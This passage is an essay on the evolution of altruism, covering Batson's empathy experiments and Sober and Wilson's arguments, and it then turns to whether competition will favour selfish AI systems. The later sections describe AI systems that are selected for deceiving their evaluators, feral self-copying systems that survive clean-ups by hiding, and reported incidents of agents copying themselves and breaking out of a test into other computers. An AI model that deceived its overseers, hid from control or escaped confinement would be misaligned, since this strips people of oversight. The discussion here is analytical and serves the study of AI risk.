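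Falk and Szech's title refers to morals, but they recorded choices at a price. A student who refused €10 when deciding alone but accepted it from a buyer may have stopped caring about the mouse, or she may have cared just as much but felt less responsible or less willing to spoil a deal for somebody else. Distinguishing these explanations would require a situation in which they lead to different choices, such as a chance to pay privately for the mouse's rescue after the market had closed.

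## Whether selection for helpful behaviour produces unselfish motives

Selection can favour help that leaves the helper worse off, but different desires can lead to the same help. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby may want the baby to feel better, or he may only want the noise to stop. Philosophers call a desire for something for its own sake an ultimate desire. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2025, gives the example of someone who wants to go to Main Street because she wants an espresso, so her desire to go there is only instrumental.

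Psychological egoism is the theory that all ultimate desires are self-interested. A father comforting his crying baby is a counterexample if he wants the baby to feel better and has no further aim. If he only wants quiet, earplugs would satisfy him equally well.

### Kindness as a covering or an accident

In a lecture at Oxford in 1893, Thomas Huxley compared people's efforts to be moral to the work of a gardener who has to keep pulling up weeds. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist', and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." In 1988 the evolutionary theorist George Williams called morality "an accidental capability produced, in its boundless stupidity, by a biological process" that normally opposes it.

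De Waal counts Ghiselin, Huxley and Williams as veneer theorists, who think morality is a thin layer over a selfish nature. But they made different claims. Ghiselin denied that people who seem altruistic have the motives they appear to have. Huxley thought that people could be good if they worked at it. Williams thought that morality arose as an accident of evolution. People could still be perfectly sincere if he was right, just as mathematicians really can do calculus even though their talent for it is probably an accident of evolution too.

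De Waal first objects that veneer theory doesn't explain how born competitors could have turned against their own nature, or why they would want to. He compares them to a shoal of piranhas that decides to become vegetarian. This is a good objection to Huxley, but Williams can answer that morality is a by-product of evolution, so nobody had to decide to have it.

His other criticism is that the evidence goes against the theory. If morality were a recent addition, it should depend on the newest parts of the brain and be unlike anything other animals do. But moral dilemmas activate emotional centres that are much older than our species, and other primates show signs of sympathy. In experiments from 1964, rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve. The monkeys were more reluctant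 to hurt those they knew.

Chimpanzees also console each other. After a fight, a bystander may go over to the loser and put an arm around its shoulders, and victims of serious attacks get more of this contact than victims of mild ones. De Waal and Filippo Aureli used the same method to look for consolation in macaques and found none. Chimpanzees also seem to remember favours. De Waal's team recorded nearly 7,000 interactions over food and found that an adult was more likely to share with another chimpanzee if that chimpanzee had groomed it earlier in the day.

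It is hard to infer an ultimate desire from these observations. The hungry monkey may have wanted to spare its companion, or just to avoid seeing its pain. A chimpanzee could repay grooming out of gratitude or to keep a useful partner. Capuchin monkeys often refuse a piece of cucumber if they see a partner get a grape for the same task, but De Waal calls their sense of fairness egocentric, since a monkey that cared about fairness in general would share when it was the one with the grape. Consolation is better evidence of concern because, as he points out, the bystander could probably just walk away.

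*Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality* (Pigliucci, 2007) reviews the four replies to de Waal in *Primates and Philosophers*. The writer Robert Wright, whom de Waal had called a veneer theorist, rejected the label and suggested that the veneer might itself be genetic. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that only humans can govern themselves by norms. Peter Singer agreed that ethics has evolutionary roots but thought that reasoning had taken it further, much as counting, a useful ability, led to higher mathematics, which has no direct evolutionary benefit.

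Philip Kitcher suspected that veneer theory was a straw man. He thought the interesting positions lay between it and the opposite view, that our ancestors already had the essentials of morality. He said chimpanzees are clearly not indifferent to one another, but psychological altruism comes in many kinds. In his view, it is too early to call human morality a "direct outgrowth" of chimpanzees' tendencies until someone finds out which kinds they have and which kinds morality needs. De Waal replied that his critics focused on what other primates lack, and he on what they share with us. His reply describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't answer Kitcher's question about which kinds of altruism they share.

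### The argument from reliability

Sober and Wilson tried to work out from evolutionary theory what motives human beings have. They doubted that experiments could settle it. As Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports, they thought that an egoist could always explain an apparently unselfish act by some psychological benefit to the person who did it, such as a warm glow or relief from guilt. So in *Unto Others* they asked which mechanism selection would have been likely to produce. Their main example was parental care, and the argument goes roughly like this:

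1. Children need a great deal of care, so selection favoured parents who dependably helped a child in trouble.
2. Two mechanisms could make a parent do this. An altruistic parent has an ultimate desire for the child to do well. A hedonistic parent's only ultimate desires are to feel pleasure and avoid pain. The thought that her child is in danger distresses her, and she helps because she believes that this will end her distress. A parent could also have both mechanisms.
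3. Selection tends to favour a mechanism if it is available, more reliable than the alternatives and no more costly to run.
4. The altruistic mechanism was available, because even a hedonistic parent has to be able to think about whether her child is doing well.
5. It costs about the same, because both mechanisms need a brain that forms beliefs and desires.
6. It is more reliable, especially in combination with the hedonistic one.
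7. So selection probably gave parents some ultimate desires for their children's welfare.

The sixth step relies on a general point about direct and indirect control. Suppose oxygen poisons a certain microbe and is more concentrated near the surface of its pond. The microbe could respond to oxygen itself or to depth. If it can detect both equally well, responding to oxygen is safer, because depth is only a rough guide to where the oxygen is. In the same way, a parent's distress is only a rough guide to whether her child needs help.

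Some invented figures show how much this could matter. For the altruistic parent, one link leads from the belief that the child is in danger to the desire to help. For the hedonistic parent there are two, from the belief to distress and from distress to the desire to help. If each link works 95% of the time, the chances that a parent helps are

altruistic: 0.95

hedonistic: 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

both mechanisms, failing independently: 1 − 0.05 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.995

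In 1,000 emergencies, the altruistic parent would fail to help 50 times, the hedonistic parent about 98 times and the parent with both mechanisms about 5 times. Sober and Wilson thought selection was most likely to produce both mechanisms together.

### Whether the premises hold

The result depends on both the number of links and their strength. If each hedonistic link worked 99% of the time and the altruistic one only 95%, the hedonistic parent would help in 98% of emergencies, more often than the altruistic parent. Her links could plausibly be stronger. Learning from reward is so old that even sea slugs do it, so selection had a very long time to make animals act on pleasure and pain. The only further change needed might then have been to make an infant's cry painful to hear.

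This also weakens the fourth step. A parent who can think about her child's welfare has the concepts needed to want it for its own sake, but she may not have the desire.

The argument could also prove too much, since the same reasoning implies that animals should avoid injury directly rather than through pain, yet people pull their hands out of a fire because it hurts. A defender can reply that a burn hurts before we have any belief about the damage, so the pain is how we find out. When a child is in danger, the parent usually believes so first, and that belief causes the distress. This reply works well for a parent who sees her son walking towards a cliff, but less well for one who hears a baby crying, since the noise is unpleasant whatever the parent believes.

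The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a different difficulty. According to Schulz (2011), in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Stich found four arguments in *Unto Others* and thought only one was initially plausible. In that argument, a hedonistic parent seems unreliable because she helps only as long as she believes that helping will relieve her distress. If she discovered that a stiff drink worked faster, she might drink instead of helping her child. Stich's *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* objects that this assumes the belief is open to revision like any other. Selection could instead have produced an assumption that motivates her in the same way but doesn't respond to evidence. The visual system, for example, treats light as coming from above, and people go on seeing bumps and dents accordingly even when they know that the lamp is on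 the floor. A parent with an equally stubborn assumption that only helping will end her distress would help even if a drink would work faster.

Stich's objection shows that a hedonistic mechanism could be as reliable as an altruistic one, but it also makes it less clear what a hedonistic mechanism is. On the usual definition, an instrumental desire is one a person has because she believes that satisfying it will get her something else she wants. If the built-in assumption isn't really a belief, and no discovery about her own comfort could stop her wanting to help, then her desire to help starts to look ultimate rather than instrumental. *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* therefore says that Sober and Wilson's best argument raises deep issues about what egoists and altruists are claiming.

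### What it costs to decide

Egoistic minds can evolve to behave just as altruistic ones would, and *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither* (Schulz, 2013) describes the result as an impasse. But selection can also favour minds that decide with less time and effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Schulz later argued that selection can favour altruism for this reason.

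An altruistic parent whose child is stuck in a tree can help without first working out what she would gain, as an egoistic parent must. Whether skipping this calculation is an advantage depends on how often helping is a mistake. Suppose that the calculation lowers fitness by 1 unit and always gives the right answer, and that helping by mistake lowers fitness by 10. If helping is a mistake in one case out of a hundred, the calculation prevents an average loss of 0.1 units, which is less than the 1 unit it uses up. If helping is a mistake in three cases out of ten, the calculation prevents an average loss of 3 units, which is more than it uses up. We might therefore expect people to have ultimate desires for the welfare of their own children, since helping them nearly always raised the parent's fitness, and to calculate more about strangers.

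A reflex would be even more efficient, since it needs no desires, but it can't adapt to a situation that calls for, say, finding a ladder. The efficiency argument is strongest for help that is nearly always worth giving but takes a different form each time, as in raising a child. It gives some reason to expect parents to have altruistic desires, but it is weaker evidence that anyone does have them, because nobody knows how much these calculations burdened our ancestors.

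Schulz and the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini have since proposed sorting altruistic desires by how they arise. In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022), they argue that selection favours an unlearned desire to help when helping is worthwhile generation after generation, and a learned one when individuals can find out for themselves whom to help. They call the unlearned kind "classical" altruism. They call a desire to help "nonclassical" if someone acquired it because helping brought rewards, since it exists for the helper's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says such a desire has a "taint" of egoism, though Piccinini and Schulz still count it as altruistic.

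Using the word "taint" comes close to inferring what a desire is like from the process that produced it. Suppose a boy begins visiting his grandmother because she gives him sweets, and over the years comes to want her to be happy for its own sake. The sweets explain how he got the desire, but he doesn't want her to be happy as a means to sweets. If she stopped giving them and he kept visiting, that would be evidence about what he wants now.

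### Elaine and the electric shocks

Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, thinks it may be premature to look for an evolutionary explanation of altruistic desires when it is far from clear whether people have any. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent about four decades trying to find out. He hypothesised that empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, produces an ultimate desire to help that person. To test this, he looked for situations in which his hypothesis and an egoistic one predict different behaviour, a method that doesn't depend on any premise about evolution.

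He first tested the egoistic explanation illustrated by Sober and Wilson's hedonistic parent: seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people help in order to stop feeling bad. If that is why they help, they should be as willing to leave as to help when leaving is easy.

In an experiment published by Batson and colleagues in 1981, 44 students watched a young woman, Elaine, appear to receive electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. They thought they were seeing her over closed-circuit television, but she was an actor on a videotape and nobody got a shock. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student whether they would take her place.

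The researchers varied two things. They told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could go. They also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half of the students her values and interests were very like their own, which tends to increase empathy, and for the other half they were very different. There were eleven students in each group, and these are the numbers who agreed to take the shocks:

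| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Low empathy** | 2 of 11 (18%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| **High empathy** | 10 of 11 (91%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

As the egoistic explanation predicts, most students with little empathy helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave. The groups were small, but if empathy made no difference when leaving was easy, a gap at least as large as that between 2 and 10 helpers would arise in this direction only about once in a thousand experiments.

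Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments, with other ways of leaving and another person in need. The exception was a version in which they told students the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt a lot of empathy then tended to help only when leaving was hard. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since someone can care about Elaine but care more about avoiding pain. But it suggests that these students' concern for a stranger was fairly weak.

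An egoist can also object that leaving the room doesn't stop people thinking about the person suffering in it. Students who felt for Elaine may have expected to go on feeling bad after they left. If only helping could relieve them, egoism and altruism both predict that they would help. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the person in need out of their minds. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people expected this to be easy.

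### Who would know

People might also help because they fear what others will think of them. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues had students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who wanted a friend. They asked some to imagine how she felt and others to focus objectively on her writing technique. Later, each student had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

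The researchers made refusal private for some students. The notes and the student's answer went in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked. The other students knew that both the experimenter and Janet would find out if they refused. Under both conditions, students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than the objective readers did. If fear of disapproval explained this difference, it should have appeared mainly when others would know about a refusal.

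Experiments from this period had few participants, and psychologists have since failed to repeat many well-known findings of this kind. The link between empathy and helping has held up, though. William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 in a preregistered online study of 680 people. They also found that asking people to imagine someone's feelings may do little to increase empathy, and that the difference between the groups comes from telling others to stay objective, which reduces it. If so, the students who imagined Janet's feelings may have responded much as people ordinarily do. But the study confirms only that empathy leads to helping, which an egoist can accept.

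Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1997 that the helper comes to feel at one with the person in need. If people stop distinguishing themselves from others, helping another person is a way of helping themselves. The researchers measured oneness by asking participants to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to say how far they would use the word "we". Neither measure shows that participants mistook another person for themselves. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself because she will be the pensioner, but a student who says "we" about herself and Elaine still knows that Elaine is the one getting the shocks. Cialdini's team also reported that oneness accounted for the helping and empathy did not, but when Batson and colleagues repeated the work with what they considered better methods, the effect of empathy reappeared.

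### Explanations that remain

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, or combination of them, fits all the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that he made a strong case against many of them but argues that others remain. For example, many people believe that God knows what they do and may punish them for it. If they also think that he is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they feel for, self-interest could explain why they help even when sealed envelopes keep their choice private. An obvious test is whether convinced atheists show the same pattern. In 1989, Batson had found that two common kinds of religious commitment among Christians went with more helping, but apparently for egoistic reasons.

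Other explanations are neither egoistic nor altruistic. A student might take Elaine's place because she thinks the person who can bear the shocks more easily should take them, and she wants to do what she should. Her ultimate desire would then be to follow a norm. Human cultures have a vast number of norms, and according to the Encyclopedia, researchers have not begun to rule them out as explanations. A norm alone doesn't explain why empathy made such a difference, so a defender of this explanation has to add that empathy reminds people of the norm or makes it seem to apply.

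Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggested in 2015 that some helping doesn't come from an ultimate desire. People may help out of habit, because helping has brought them rewards before, or from an inborn tendency that helped their ancestors reproduce. In the second case, selection would have produced the helpful behaviour without producing either a selfish or an unselfish motive.

How much these alternatives matter depends on the claim. If people ever help just because it is right, it is wrong to infer that they must be selfish because selection rewards only reproductive success. But showing that selection has made people care about one another requires evidence that they want others to do well, not just that they want to follow norms.

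Very young children are useful here because they have had less time to learn norms or to worry about their reputations. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room without being asked to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy or get around obstacles. In another study, rewarding 20-month-olds for helping seemed to make them less inclined to help, which is hard to explain if they had been helping for rewards. These studies control for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's do. The children may have been praised for helping at home, and a child who enjoys praise could help without caring whether the adult needs it.

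## Whether competition among future agents will favour ruthless ones

Human parents probably care about their children partly because parents who did so left more descendants. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that nothing comparable will make advanced AI systems care about people. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They differ from one another, new systems resemble the older ones that developers copied or imitated, and some designs spread more than others.
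2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. What sustains altruism in nature will not hold between AI systems and people.
4. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour ruthless agents. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its own system not to get caught. The second system has more ways to make money, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies will also hand over more decisions to their systems, because those that wait for a person to approve everything will be slower than their rivals.

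For the third premise, he considers the ways altruism evolves. Reciprocity requires people to have something to offer, and they may have nothing once AI systems do everything better. Kinship works against people, since AI systems resemble one another far more than they resemble people. And a group of only AI systems would probably outcompete a group that also had to support people.

He uses "selfish", much as Dawkins does, to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. He also says that such systems would have no motivation to cooperate with people, but this is a claim about motives and doesn't follow from a definition based on behaviour. The danger he describes doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that takes what people need is dangerous whatever its motives.

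The third premise is weakest while people control the copying of AI systems. People can reward a helpful system by making more copies of it, so helping them does not reduce its evolutionary fitness. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) raises the possibility that people and AI will come to depend on each other so heavily that selection acts on the two together. Selection might then favour systems that keep their people thriving, but only while the combination does better than AI would alone. Hendrycks doubts that this condition would hold.

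### Two meanings of "natural selection"

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that "natural selection" changes meaning between the two premises. In the first, it covers anything that meets Lewontin's conditions, which don't specify where the variants come from or who chooses among them. Breeding also meets these conditions, and it made Belyaev's foxes tame. In the second premise, the term has to mean blind selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses which variants reproduce, because that is the kind that tends to produce selfish animals.

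Hendrycks thought the difference between natural and artificial selection had little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether Lewontin's conditions hold, but they think it is decisive for predicting agents' temperament.

To repair the argument, Hendrycks would have to show that AI systems will undergo blind selection. He expects this because competition will push people to give up control. Boudry and Friederich's point about meaning doesn't refute that reason, but it shows how much the argument depends on it.

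They also think that selection can be more or less Darwinian. Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher who warned of "Darwinian paranoia", proposed comparing evolving populations along several dimensions at once, as points in what he calls a Darwinian space. Typical cases of natural selection lie close together in this space, and doubtful ones lie further out. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves at different rates but have no source of new variants. Applied to AI, the comparison looks roughly like this:

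| | Typical wild animals | Commercial AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of new variants** | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly engineers' ideas, with some trial and error |
| **Size of the changes** | Usually small | Often large, including completely new designs |
| **Inheritance** | From parents | From many earlier systems, including competitors' |
| **What decides which variants spread** | Survival and mating | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

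Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers borrow freely from one another, because separate lines of descent then mix. But borrowing can also help a harmful trait spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and a company could copy a rival's manipulative sales technique within a week. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row of the table, which is the only row that gives much reassurance.

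### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Biologists disagree about how to define domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) write in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that none of the many existing definitions consistently separates domestic populations from others. But Boudry and Friederich's argument requires only that people control reproduction, whether or not that counts as domestication.

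AI systems were clearly domesticated in this sense when the paper was written. Developers decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also had reasons to reject systems that were deceitful or hungry for power. People did much the same with dogs, killing those that attacked them or keeping those dogs from breeding.

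Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, but the dogs and the AI systems would both be domesticated. The outcome depends on what the breeders want, so the argument is reassuring only if they want the right things.

Breeders also have to measure the right things. A breeder who deliberately selects the hens that lay best individually may get bullies, even though she doesn't want them.

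Hendrycks's supporters could say that the same mistake happens on a larger scale in a market, since nobody chooses its overall result. Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights and regulators punish carelessness. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case for nuclear power.

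The comparison works best where harm is easy to see and falls on the customer, as in a plane crash. An AI system that helps its owner by cheating strangers harms people who didn't buy it, and they may never find out. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and engineers understand its workings much less well. They add that plant breeders worked for centuries without knowing about genes. That is only partly reassuring, because those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

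### Selecting for deception without meaning to

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. They say natural selection could make a system deceptive only if deceptiveness built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

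A mathematical model gives a reason to think that it could. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program gets for its descendants. Selection in the model is therefore under human control. Suppose that people go by their impression of how useful a program is, and that this impression is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at misleading them:

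program A: 8 + 0 = 8

program B: 8 + 3 = 11

Agent B gets more computing power than agent A, although it is no more useful. Harris shows that evolution in such a system favours both usefulness and deception. To be favoured, B only has to arise as a variant, perhaps one that words its mistakes more confidently. It doesn't have to be selfish beforehand or want anything at all.

The result depends on the sum of the two parts. If evaluators catch deception often enough and penalise it heavily, the second part becomes negative and honest programs win. Harris suggests basing reproduction on how well programs perform a well-defined computational task, not on human judgment. That would help with flattery, but an objective measure can still favour ruthlessness, as it can when breeders select hens by egg count. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and doesn't let them adapt their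 designs to how people behave.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich describe AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision as feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed by themselves. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if the copies also varied and competed for money and computing power, because blind selection would then begin. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge jungle and fills it with robots that fight for control of a factory. The winners print copies of themselves, and each generation is deadlier than the last.

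They don't count it as blind selection if an advanced AI plans its own successors, because the AI has foresight. This is correct by definition, but it doesn't make people any safer, since the AI's foresight protects people only if the AI wants them protected.

Systems that started out docile might also not stay docile. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), traits drift away unless selection maintains them. Suppose that docility makes no difference to how well feral systems copy themselves, and that each copying has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying a system's docility. After 1,000 generations, only about 37% of the systems would still be docile, even with no selection against docility. If docile systems were also easier to catch and delete, docility would disappear much faster.

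### The exchange of 2026

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a warning in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is almost the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral systems. But they think breeding AI could lead to an ecosystem scenario, and that Boudry and Friederich are too reassuring.

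One of their reasons is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, whereas farmers have selected sheep for wool and cows for milk, which didn't make the animals any harder to control. People control other species largely by being cleverer than them. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are as easy to control as ever, because playing better didn't give them a desire to escape.

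Chess is a poor test, since a chess program can only choose moves. An agent with access to the internet can use the same general ability to fix a server or to break into one. Boudry is right that ability doesn't bring a desire for power. But *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Selection can favour agents that escape even if they have no desire to.

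Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and criminals affect which versions spread. They think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of uncoordinated farmers bred the medieval varieties of crops and dogs, each to suit themselves. He argues that animals are less likely to converge on a single type, such as a selfish one, if their breeders want different things.

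This answer works where tastes differ, but it fails for a trait that succeeds with nearly all selectors. If some people choose AI companions for humour and others for sympathy, but everybody tends to keep the one that is most painful to give up, then companions of every kind will become hard to give up. Boudry accepts that companies may select for addictiveness, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. He blames human greed instead of blind evolution, but smokers got cancer whichever was to blame.

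He agrees with the warning that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose that a million feral copies exist, that one in 1,000 is good at hiding, and that a clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders:

| | Ordinary copies | Good hiders | Share of good hiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| **After one clean-up** | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
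| **After two clean-ups** | 100 | 250 | 71% |

The clean-ups remove nearly all the copies, but if the survivors multiply again, most of the new population will be good at hiding. The biologists conclude that control over reproduction has to be centralised and complete. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. He would use domesticated AI systems to hunt the feral ones. Whether that works depends on how quickly each side adapts. Past computer viruses are weak evidence about software that improves itself, because people mostly wrote them by hand.

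Müller and his colleagues disagree with Boudry most about how close the danger is. They see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it and tests the new version. Boudry points out that people choose the programming problems used as tests, so people still determine which agents have descendants.

In July, *PNAS* published Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral", which condenses these arguments, alongside a response. In that response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million uses will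 produce about 100 disasters.

They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They admit that this ability did not come from evolution, but it makes an ecosystem possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance. He also denies that language models deceive anyone in the biologist's sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, but whether a model fools a user has no effect on its future copies.

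This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, a model's behaviour affects what its successors are like. Companies can select against only the deception they detect, so deception they miss has an advantage.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that people have less complete control over AI systems than Boudry's "total domestication" suggests. But escape alone isn't enough for blind selection, which also requires agents to reproduce, with copies that vary and pass on their differences.

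Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. To enforce one, regulators would need to know when a system counts as evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want a measurable way to distinguish breeding from ecosystems.

### The argument that competition removes everything else

According to an older argument about the distant future, competition that goes on long enough removes anything that makes competitors less effective, including whatever makes their lives worth living. This argument doesn't depend on whether selection is blind.

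In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world of minds that run as software and can copy themselves. Some spend time on art, play and friendship, and others only work. If working is all that helps a mind to multiply, those that only work take over. Even consciousness might disappear, if an unconscious program could do the same jobs with fewer resources. The economist Robin Hanson had applied similar reasoning to space colonisation in 1998. The colonists at the frontier are always descended from those who left the last star system soonest and travelled fastest, so the frontier fills with colonists who use up resources in order to move on. Scott Alexander generalised the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Whenever someone can gain a competitive advantage by giving up something else they value, those who do it prosper, and the rest have to do the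 same or disappear.

The arithmetic behind this is powerful. Suppose that altruists and their rivals start with equal resources, but caring about others slows the altruists' growth by 1% in each generation. After *n* generations,

altruists' resources ÷ rivals' resources = 0.99ⁿ

After 1,000 generations this is about 0.00004, so the altruists have 0.004% as much as their rivals. Smaller handicaps are much less damaging over the same period:

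| Handicap per generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% |
| **0.01%** | 99% | 90% |
| **0.1%** | 90% | 37% |
| **1%** | 37% | 0.004% |

Harris proves more generally that a lineage's share shrinks towards zero if its long-run growth rate is lower than its competitors'. But in the first row, where altruists have no handicap, they lose nothing, however long the competition lasts. So the argument depends on whether caring about others is a recurring disadvantage.

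### Patient altruists

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that competition among future agents need not favour ruthless ones. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy beings can claim stars as fast as anyone else, and create the beings once no stars are left to claim. Paul Christiano, another researcher, made the related argument in 2013 that people who care about the distant future have as much reason as anyone to survive and gain influence, so selection has no particular tendency to remove them.

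On this view, competition can put selfish people at a disadvantage instead of altruists. Suppose a selfish man and an altruist start with equal wealth, and the selfish man spends 1% of his on luxuries in each generation while the altruist reinvests everything. After 1,000 generations, the selfish man has 0.004% as much as the altruist. Competition then works against impatience, whether people are impatient for their own pleasure or for other people's.

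Christiano later used the name "strategy-stealing" for the assumption that agents with good values can copy whatever works for their competitors. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, explains it with a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. They can behave identically until the end, when one makes happy beings and the other makes paperclips. The utilitarian can also have others do the work. A parent who hires a guard to protect her children uses the guard's strength to serve her own values, and people who can no longer compete as workers might similarly rely on AI systems that act for them.

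An agent can give up some resources in every generation without falling far behind its rivals. Suppose that altruists start with 100 units, that all resources double in each generation, and that the altruists must set aside 1 unit per generation to keep a fixed number of people alive and well. That unit is 1% of their resources at first, but the fraction shrinks rapidly. Their resources never fall below 98% of their rivals'. So an AI system could support humanity for ever with very little competitive disadvantage, provided that the amount needed doesn't grow in step with its resources.

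However, a lineage can still lose out when its handicap shrinks over time. In one of Harris's examples, a lineage grows at 1/2 of its competitor's rate in the first generation, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. After 1,000 generations it has only about a thousandth as much as its competitor, and its share keeps falling towards zero. A lineage avoids this if and only if all its handicaps add up to a finite total.

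### Where good values might still lose

Carlsmith doubts that good agents can always copy the winning strategy. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which values nothing except growing and consuming as fast as possible. If burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% sooner, a locust would do it, but a utilitarian or an AI that wants paperclips would not, because they want to use the galaxy.

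Carlsmith knows people who think locusts aren't much of a threat, because ships would soon reach their maximum speed and a settled galaxy would be easy to defend. If they are right, the handicap ends when expansion does. A 1% handicap that lasts only 50 generations leaves the altruists with 61% as much as the locusts, a serious loss but far from extinction. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics, and he is wary of anyone confident about wars between galaxies.

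Moral limits may also be a handicap, because an agent that refuses to lie or exploit others can't copy a strategy that requires either. Carlsmith adds that the most competitive way of organising a society might involve great suffering or tyranny. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but the political systems of that period are a small sample of those that could exist.

This limits the reply about patient altruists. Their values may survive, but they have to act as their rivals do until the competition ends. If cheating and killing bring success, an altruist who copies her rivals acts ruthlessly, and one who refuses may fall behind. How much competition favours ruthlessness therefore depends on how often ruthless acts bring success, as it did among lions and langurs.

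### What coordination would change

Alexander illustrates the problem with a lake that has 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm in the lake $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run:

nobody filters: 1,000 − 1,000 = $0 each

everybody filters: 1,000 − 300 = $700 each

one farm stops filtering: $999 for that farm, $699 for each of the others

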